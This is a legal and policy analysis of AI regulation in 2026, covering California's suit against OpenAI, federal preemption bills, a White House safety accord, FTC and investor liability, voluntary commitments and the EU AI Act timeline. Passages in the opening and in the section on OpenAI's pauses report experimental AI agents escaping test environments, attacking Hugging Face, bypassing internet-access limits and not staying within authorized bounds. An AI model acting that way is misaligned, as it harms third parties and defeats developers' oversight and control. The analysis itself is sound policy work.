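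The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during training and testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had investigated openly and would keep working with his office.

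The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and says it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says other developers have the same problem. If so, the company looks less unusual, but it is also harder to argue that nobody could have predicted the attack.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unlawful because it violates another statute, so a violation of SB 53 could also support a claim under this law. Neither law requires a company to have deployed a model, which matters because OpenAI was still testing the models at issue.

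The older laws also let the state seek two remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not provide. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but the state may be able to prove many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If Bonta could show that OpenAI misled the public in thousands of separate communications, the Unfair Competition Law could cost the company far more than a single $1 million penalty under SB 53. The nuisance claim looks harder because the state has to show harm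 to the public, and the victim of the July attack was a private company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices also endanger critical infrastructure.

At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. A developer's legal exposure therefore depends on general laws as well as AI statutes, and the general laws have so far produced more court cases.

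### The executive order against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit what states can do about AI. Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, but Congress has to pass the federal law first. Congress came close to imposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband program money left over after they have paid to build networks.

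Neither the funding condition nor the task force cancels a state law. A state can keep its law and give up the money, or dispute whether the president may attach that condition to a grant Congress created. The task force needs a legal ground for a judge to strike the law down, and the executive order doesn't supply one.

The order itself suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. SB 53 does affect companies and customers far outside California, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A challenge would be more likely to succeed against a state law that favored local developers, but SB 53 applies equally to Californian companies and others.

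The First Amendment may give developers a stronger argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they treated hate speech and similar content, because it thought the state was probably forcing them to speak about controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 makes it publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. California would answer that it requires facts about a product's safety, as it does in other industries. That answer seems convincing for test results and security measures, but weaker for a company's predictions about what future models might do.

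The easiest way to challenge SB 53 would be to argue that it conflicts with federal law, but there is no federal safety statute for frontier models. The administration therefore also needs Congress to act, and on March 20, 2026, the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

After the order, Illinois still passed its frontier law, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a trade group's request for a veto. It is harder to know how many legislators the order discouraged. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

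### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has mostly argued about what the public would get in return for preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

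The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws.

Senate negotiators were considering a more forceful bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the federal government block unsafe models. None of the state frontier laws requires official approval of a model's safety before release, so even a supporter of those laws might have accepted this trade.

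The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled, and on September 29 Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

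Cruz's objection shows that one senator opposed passing the bill that way, but not how a majority would have voted. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, but the Senate was about to leave Washington until after the election.

Democrats then won both chambers of the next Congress, and the House bill changed direction. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and let states go further (floor preemption). It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

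Floor preemption would give companies much less of what they want. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on a December panel that companies need one standard for all 50 states and that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Fiefia replied that states must be able to respond to new risks and that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would reduce the differences between states without lowering the standard.

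Schruers's argument is stronger for AI regulation generally than for frontier models. One of his examples was age verification, where a state may require a company to check users' ages but also restrict the data needed to do so. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois already share their thresholds, which exempt small firms from the penalties. These laws could still diverge, and a federal minimum would create new disputes. For example, if a state required more testing than Congress did but imposed smaller fines, a court might have to decide whether the state's law was more protective.

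Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House if every member voted.

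## Voluntary commitments and pressure on reputation

While Congress debated bills, the White House relied on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promises to control and audit its own models. A company that breaks the Accord faces no fine or loss of license. The promise will constrain a company only if another law makes it enforceable or if the company would lose business by breaking it.

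### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. When the White House listed the companies in December, it named Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

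The monitoring applies during both training and deployment, so on paper the Accord covers models that a developer uses only internally. The deployment duties in California's SB 53 do not cover those models.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, but nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish them or show them to the government, so the public may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

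Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

The original text gave no deadlines, so nobody could tell when a company was late. On December 3, members of the White House AI task force met with the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

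Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting gave the Accord more weight. The deadlines make some failures easy to spot. If a company has no auditor on January 1, anyone can call that a broken promise. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring a small consultancy on December 30 and giving it very little access.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

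The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive.

The FTC can use this power against a company that made a promise no law required. The video-call company Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from seeing customers' meetings. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could give it access. No statute required Zoom to offer that kind of encryption, but it could not lawfully claim to offer it if it didn't.

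The FTC would have a good case against an AI company whose website said that an independent auditor had confirmed its safety controls when the company had never hired one. A hospital choosing a model to handle patient records might well rely on that claim. The case would be weaker if the company simply missed the Accord's December deadline and said nothing, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that the promise was false when the company made it. The agency would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it went on letting customers believe it had kept it.

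The Accord's pledge of "robust internal controls" would also be hard to enforce, because it could describe almost any serious effort.

Even a successful case usually doesn't lead to a fine for a first violation. Instead, the company is put under an order, often agreed in a settlement, that forbids it from repeating the deception and may require it to keep records or submit to outside assessments. These orders commonly last 20 years. Zoom paid no money under its order, but had to set up a security program and have an outsider assess it every two years.

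The FTC can seek civil penalties of about $53,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order to settle charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC alleged that it had violated that order. The original promises did eventually lead to a large penalty, but only after two cases and seven years.

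The Supreme Court has since made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it unanimously held that the provision the agency had mainly used to seek refunds in federal court did not authorize them. The agency can still seek refunds, but more slowly, by first obtaining an order through its own proceedings and then showing a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

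### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On September 30, 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken early steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. It would examine unfair and deceptive practices, probably including harm to consumers from AI systems that escape their developers' control.

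FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported, but the companies under investigation would be more likely to face an order first unless the agency found that they had broken an existing order or rule. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

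The FTC may rely more on its power over unfair practices, which applies even if a developer made no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This definition fits well when an AI agent deletes a customer's files. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because an experimental model attacked a business during testing, although the FTC could argue that the attack also endangered the platform's users.

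The inquiry also shows how the administration answers people who want new AI laws. Trump has said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to." FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended the White House meeting on September 29 and has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. But this approach depends on officials bringing cases. Ferguson has aligned the FTC with Trump's priorities, and a finding that a signatory had deceived the public about its safety controls would embarrass the White House as well as the company.

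### Promises in private lawsuits

Investors can sue without waiting for an agency. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, they can recover losses if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, they relied on it, and it caused their loss. If a company sells shares to the public through a registration statement, buyers can sue over a false statement in that document that mattered to investors, without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is now exposed to both kinds of claim.

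These suits can make companies pay for misleading promises about safety. In April 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors sued, saying Massey had misled them about its safety record and commitment to safety. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. Shareholders could sue because Massey had talked about safety and its share price fell when the truth came out; the deaths alone would not have given them a claim.

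Judges often dismiss suits over vaguer statements. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that investors could not reasonably rely on a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to following the rules. A developer that tells investors it "takes safety seriously" therefore faces little legal risk. The risk is greater if it tells them an outside auditor tests every model before release when the auditor tests only some of them.

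A promise can also help an injured person win a negligence suit. That person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury. A judge or jury decides what counts as reasonable care, and ordinary industry practice is evidence of it. If six leading developers have promised to hire outside auditors, the injured person's lawyer can ask why the defendant didn't hire one.

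Industry practice isn't conclusive, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners hadn't installed radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer that follows the Accord could still be negligent if the Accord requires too little. Breaking the Accord would not automatically make a developer negligent either, and the victim would still have to show that an auditor would probably have prevented the harm.

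Like the penalties in SB 53, such lawsuits may encourage companies to limit their liability by making vaguer promises, such as "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause".

### How companies kept their earlier promises

In July 2023, the Biden White House persuaded seven companies to make eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government created no way to monitor whether the companies complied.

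In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents through the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator it had visibly met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

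The companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, while Apple scored 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A developer might have excellent security for its weights but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Most of the commitments didn't require public disclosure. The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

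The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. A company that already tested its models in June 2023 would get full credit for continuing. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group about 45 percent. They suspected that the promises had been a better fit for the first group's business practices.

At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies each promised to publish a framework that set limits on severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those limits. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

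Twelve of the twenty companies had published a frontier safety policy by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise to publish one. Other counts put the number at six, apparently because they leave out IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

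Publishing a framework is easier than fulfilling the rest of the Seoul promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included a clear statement of the greatest risk a company would accept, a named executive responsible for risk, and safeguards specified before a danger appears. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance.

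The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. A framework combining the best answer any company gave to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have scored much higher by adopting one another's answers.

The scores are low partly because nuclear power has had decades to develop its safety practices and the researchers deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The most important finding for enforcement, which doesn't depend on the exact scores, is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and an outsider can't show that a company broke a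 promise to consider something.

The study graded what companies promised in their frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its own rules. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised in its framework.

Companies can also weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, published reviewers' grades for AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+. If a company can weaken or drop its most demanding promise and still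 rank first, the rankings give it little reason to keep that promise.

### Who punishes a company with a bad reputation

The argument for voluntary commitments is that a company with a bad reputation will lose money even if no court fines it. Economists have tested this by measuring how far a company's market value falls when news of its misconduct breaks, then subtracting fines and other legal costs. The remainder is their estimate of the damage to the company's reputation, meaning the sales it will lose and the worse terms it will get from lenders and suppliers.

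Reputational losses can far exceed legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that American securities regulators had pursued for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties. For every $100 million by which a company had falsely inflated its market value, it lost on average that $100 million when the truth came out, another $36 million for expected legal penalties, and $271 million from damage to its reputation.

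By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found little sign of a reputational penalty for breaking environmental laws in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Share prices also fell in these cases, but the losses were about the same size as the fines, damages and cleanup costs.

The likely explanation is that the two kinds of misconduct hurt different people. A company that lies in its accounts cheats its investors, who will charge more the next time it needs their money. Customers and suppliers may also wonder whether they can trust the company. A factory that pollutes a river hurts people living downstream, most of whom never bought anything from it and so have no business to take away, while its customers still get the same product at the same price.

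*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this explanation on British financial companies. When regulators announced penalties for misconduct that had hurt customers or investors, the companies' share prices fell far more than the penalties could explain. The study found no reputational loss when the misconduct had hurt only outsiders.

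A weakness of this method is that it attributes to reputation any loss that legal costs don't explain. Some of that loss may reflect other news, such as the discovery that the company's managers are incompetent. But such news would not easily explain why the unexplained loss is so large when the victims are investors and so small when they are strangers to the company.

For AI, this suggests that reputation protects paying customers much better than it protects everyone else. A developer has strong reasons to prevent its model from leaking a bank's records or deleting a programmer's files, because these customers can switch to a competitor. It has weaker reasons to prevent a terrorist from using the model to hurt people who are not its customers. Reputation is therefore least reliable against the most serious risks that governments worry about, because those risks mostly fall on such people.

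Pressure on reputation may work better in AI than in polluting industries. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the developer's customers might worry that it would misuse theirs too. Researchers who think a lab is reckless can also take jobs at another one, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

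One company's failure can also hurt its competitors. Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that Volkswagen's emissions scandal reduced American sales of other German cars. If the public blamed the whole AI industry for one developer's disaster, every developer would have a reason to want the others to keep their promises. But each would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness, which could weaken its reasons to be careful.

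### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and fall of 2026 show how hard it is to identify the effect of reputation. The company repeatedly stopped or delayed work after its agents broke out of test environments, though no publicly known government order required it to.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training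 run on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3.

OpenAI announced a broader pause later in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

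Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Reputation is a plausible motive for all of this. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI, and announcing a pause let it show customers and officials that it was taking the problem seriously. But a company that cared only about safety would probably also have paused after discovering that its controls had failed, so the timing fits both explanations. Shelving GPT-6.1 looks less like an attempt to win public credit, since the news came out through a newspaper report.

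OpenAI's own safety policy may explain the August pauses better. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical level while it is still in development. Once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, continuing without stronger controls would have been hard to reconcile with the framework. If this is why OpenAI stopped, its own policy affected its behavior even though stopping was costly. That would be better evidence that voluntary commitments work than any of the scores for what companies published.

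The law may have strengthened that policy, because breaking the framework could have brought a penalty under SB 53, and the FTC had begun looking into AI companies. A $1 million penalty would hardly matter to OpenAI, but a record that it kept training models after it knew its controls had failed would have hurt it in any later lawsuit. California didn't sue over the Hugging Face attack until November, so the suit can't have caused the pauses, although OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated one.

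Commercial motives would explain the decision to delay GPT-6.1 particularly well. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts needs the agent to stay within its instructions. If the agent doesn't, it may hurt OpenAI's own customers first, and Karpoff and his colleagues would expect those customers' reaction to cost the company the most. The delay could therefore have been ordinary quality control.

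The September training pause is harder to explain as quality control, because it interrupted research on models that customers weren't yet using. It could have delayed OpenAI relative to its competitors, so it is better evidence that the company was acting on safety concerns or fear of legal trouble. OpenAI also kept the decision about when to resume, and a pause that depends on the developer's own confidence can end whenever the developer says it is confident enough.

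## When a model is finished before the rules apply

OpenAI could pause its own training within days because nobody else had to agree. A government usually has to make a rule, find out that a company is breaking it and issue an order, all before the company does something that nobody can undo. If R, D and O stand for the time each step takes, and U for the time until the irreversible act, the government succeeds only if

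R + D + O < U

with the clock starting when officials recognize the danger. The sum assumes that the steps follow one another. Officials can save time by, for example, watching developers while the legislature is still debating. If a suitable law already exists, R is zero, which is largely why the Commerce Department could take two of Anthropic's models offline in June three days after their release.

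U depends on which act can't be undone. If the worry is that a developer will publish a model's weights, U ends on the day of publication. A developer can more easily reverse a release on its own servers, although switching off the model doesn't undo what users have already done with it. Harm can also occur before release. OpenAI had not released the models behind July's attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that began at release would have come too late.

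### The AI Act's calendar

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models began more than five years later.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models released from this date |
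| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Providers of models released before August 2, 2025, must comply |

The EU reacted to chatbots faster than the five years suggest. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission got its enforcement powers about 32 months after the political agreement of December 2023.

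The year between the start of the European duties and the start of fines is a long time in this industry. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn held the top position. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a year would hold about seven leads of that length. The count treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so leads would be somewhat longer under a stricter count.

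Similar models also face very different deadlines depending on their release dates. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. Epoch AI's speculative estimates of training computation are 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, fifty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, less than a seventh as much. If xAI offered Grok 4 in Europe from the start, it has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance, while OpenAI got no extra time for GPT-5.

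The extra time makes practical sense because a company that trained a model in 2023 may not have kept the records that a later law requires. According to the law firm BCLP, the Commission doesn't require providers to retrain these older models, or make them unlearn data, where this isn't possible for past actions or where information about the training data is missing. By August 2027, though, the youngest of these models will be two years old, and many customers will have moved to newer ones.

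### A 30-day review and a seven-week lead

The voluntary government review in the June 2026 order can last up to 30 days. A developer that would otherwise lead for seven weeks could lose about 61 percent of that time if it accepted the full review while its competitors released their models immediately. The same delay would have taken about 9 percent of GPT-4's 352-day lead.

If every leading developer accepted the same delay, each model would arrive 30 days later and their leads over one another would not change. A developer that cared only about sales might therefore prefer a compulsory review to a voluntary one, as long as the government applied it to everyone.

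The review might not delay a release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's estimate that developers' internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones. If a developer spends those two months on its own tests, the government could run its tests at the same time.

A rule that begins at release can miss months of private use. METR's estimate of two months is longer than the median lead in Epoch AI's index, so a developer may use a new model privately for longer than the model later stays at the top. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

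### Models that stay inside the company

California's SB 53 applies to internal use more clearly than European law does. But by default, the state receives a large developer's summary of its internal-use risks only every three months.

With three months between summaries, a model can be released before the state receives the summary that covers it. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on a random day in the reporting period and publishes its weights two months later. The next summary would be due before publication in about two-thirds of such cases. In the other third, the state would receive it after anyone could have downloaded the model. On average, the summary would arrive about six and a half weeks after internal use began, leaving roughly two weeks before publication to read it, investigate and act. These figures assume that the developer assesses the model immediately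 and includes it in the next summary.

The AI Act doesn't say plainly whether it covers internal use. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. Pistillo draws a broader argument from the Act's text, which distinguishes a model from a system built around it.

A model becomes subject to the act when its provider places it on the EU market. A system also becomes subject to it when its provider "puts it into service", which the act defines to include supplying the system for the provider's own use in the EU. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, adds that if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. For serious work, developers usually connect a model to code, files and other tools, which makes it part of a system. If a developer's engineers in Dublin used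 such a system, the act could apply to the model before any customer had seen it.

A developer would point to another sentence of the same recital, which excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect anyone's rights. Using a model to design its successor might look purely internal. The Commission could reply that the successor is the product and that the design work is essential to it.

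The developer might also invoke the exemption for models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, partly because the act treats product-oriented research separately. The commentary compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which gives lighter treatment to experiments done on a small scale and under controlled conditions. A small model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive, so that they could study deception, would fit that description, but a system that makes the next commercial model cheaper to train would not.

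The comparison with chemicals has limits. Scale can't settle whether a project is scientific, since the particle collider at CERN is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is also uncertain, because a discovery made out of curiosity may be used in a commercial training run three months later. Pistillo thinks the scope of the act remains an open question, and no court has ruled on it.

A company might avoid the European argument by limiting a new model to staff in San Francisco until it was ready for release. The act also covers some systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it, so research written by the model and sent to the Dublin office might still count unless the company kept that research in California too.

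### What remains possible after training

Once a model is finished, an order to stop training it is useless. If a statute gives officials the power, they can still demand tests or better security before release, and they can try to restrict access as long as the weights are not public.

A government can sometimes have a model destroyed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed with its users' photos. That case rested on alleged deception, so an agency would need some other reason to demand the deletion of a model that a developer had trained lawfully before a legislature changed the rules.

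Deleting a model also may not remove what it contributed to later work. By the time an order arrives, the developer may have trained a successor on the old model's answers or used code the old model wrote. An order that named only the old model would leave the successor running, but if the order covered successors too, it would be hard to decide how many later models to include.

### New laws and old conduct

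If developers finish a model before a rule takes effect, the law protects them mainly from punishment for training it.

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish people for conduct that was legal at the time. The Supreme Court has treated this as a limit on criminal punishment since *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Congress could not pass a law in 2028 that sent an executive to prison for a training run that was lawful in 2026.

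The protection against retroactive civil laws is weaker. Barbara Landgraf left her job in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. Federal employment law did not then allow damages for this. Congress allowed them in 1991, while her appeal was pending, and she asked the courts to apply the change to her case. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against her.

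Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court should first ask whether Congress clearly said which past events a law covers. If Congress didn't, the court asks whether applying the law would take away rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or "impose new duties with respect to transactions already completed". If it would, the court presumes that Congress did not intend the law to apply to those events.

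Congress can override the presumption and impose civil liability for past conduct if it says so clearly. Courts have also read the Superfund law of 1980 to make companies pay for cleaning up waste they dumped before the law existed. But there are outer limits, and in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a law as applied to a company that had to fund health benefits for miners it had employed decades earlier.

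More importantly for AI, a law isn't retroactive just because it applies to something that already exists. In *Chicago & Alton Railroad v. Tranbarger* (1915), Missouri required railroads to put drainage through their embankments, including existing ones. The Supreme Court rejected a railroad's claim that this was an ex post facto law, because the state was penalizing the company for how it maintained its embankment after the law passed, not for how it had built it.

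A model on a server is in much the same position. A legislature probably couldn't fine a developer for failing to file a notice before a training run that ended last year, at least without clearly stating that it meant to. But it could require the developer to test the model before continuing to sell it, because each further month of sales is new conduct. The two extra years Europe gave older models were therefore a legislative choice, and American legislators could choose differently.

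In the EU, providers of new models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. If it now tried to fine a company for a breach that began and ended in that year, the company could argue that no penalty was available when it acted. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and companies would probably argue that the same protection should apply to fines this large. A breach that continued after August 2, 2026, would be much easier to punish.

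### The incentive to finish early

If a law exempts products that already exist when it takes effect, companies have a reason to finish products before that date and keep them in use afterward. The best evidence of both effects comes from pollution law.

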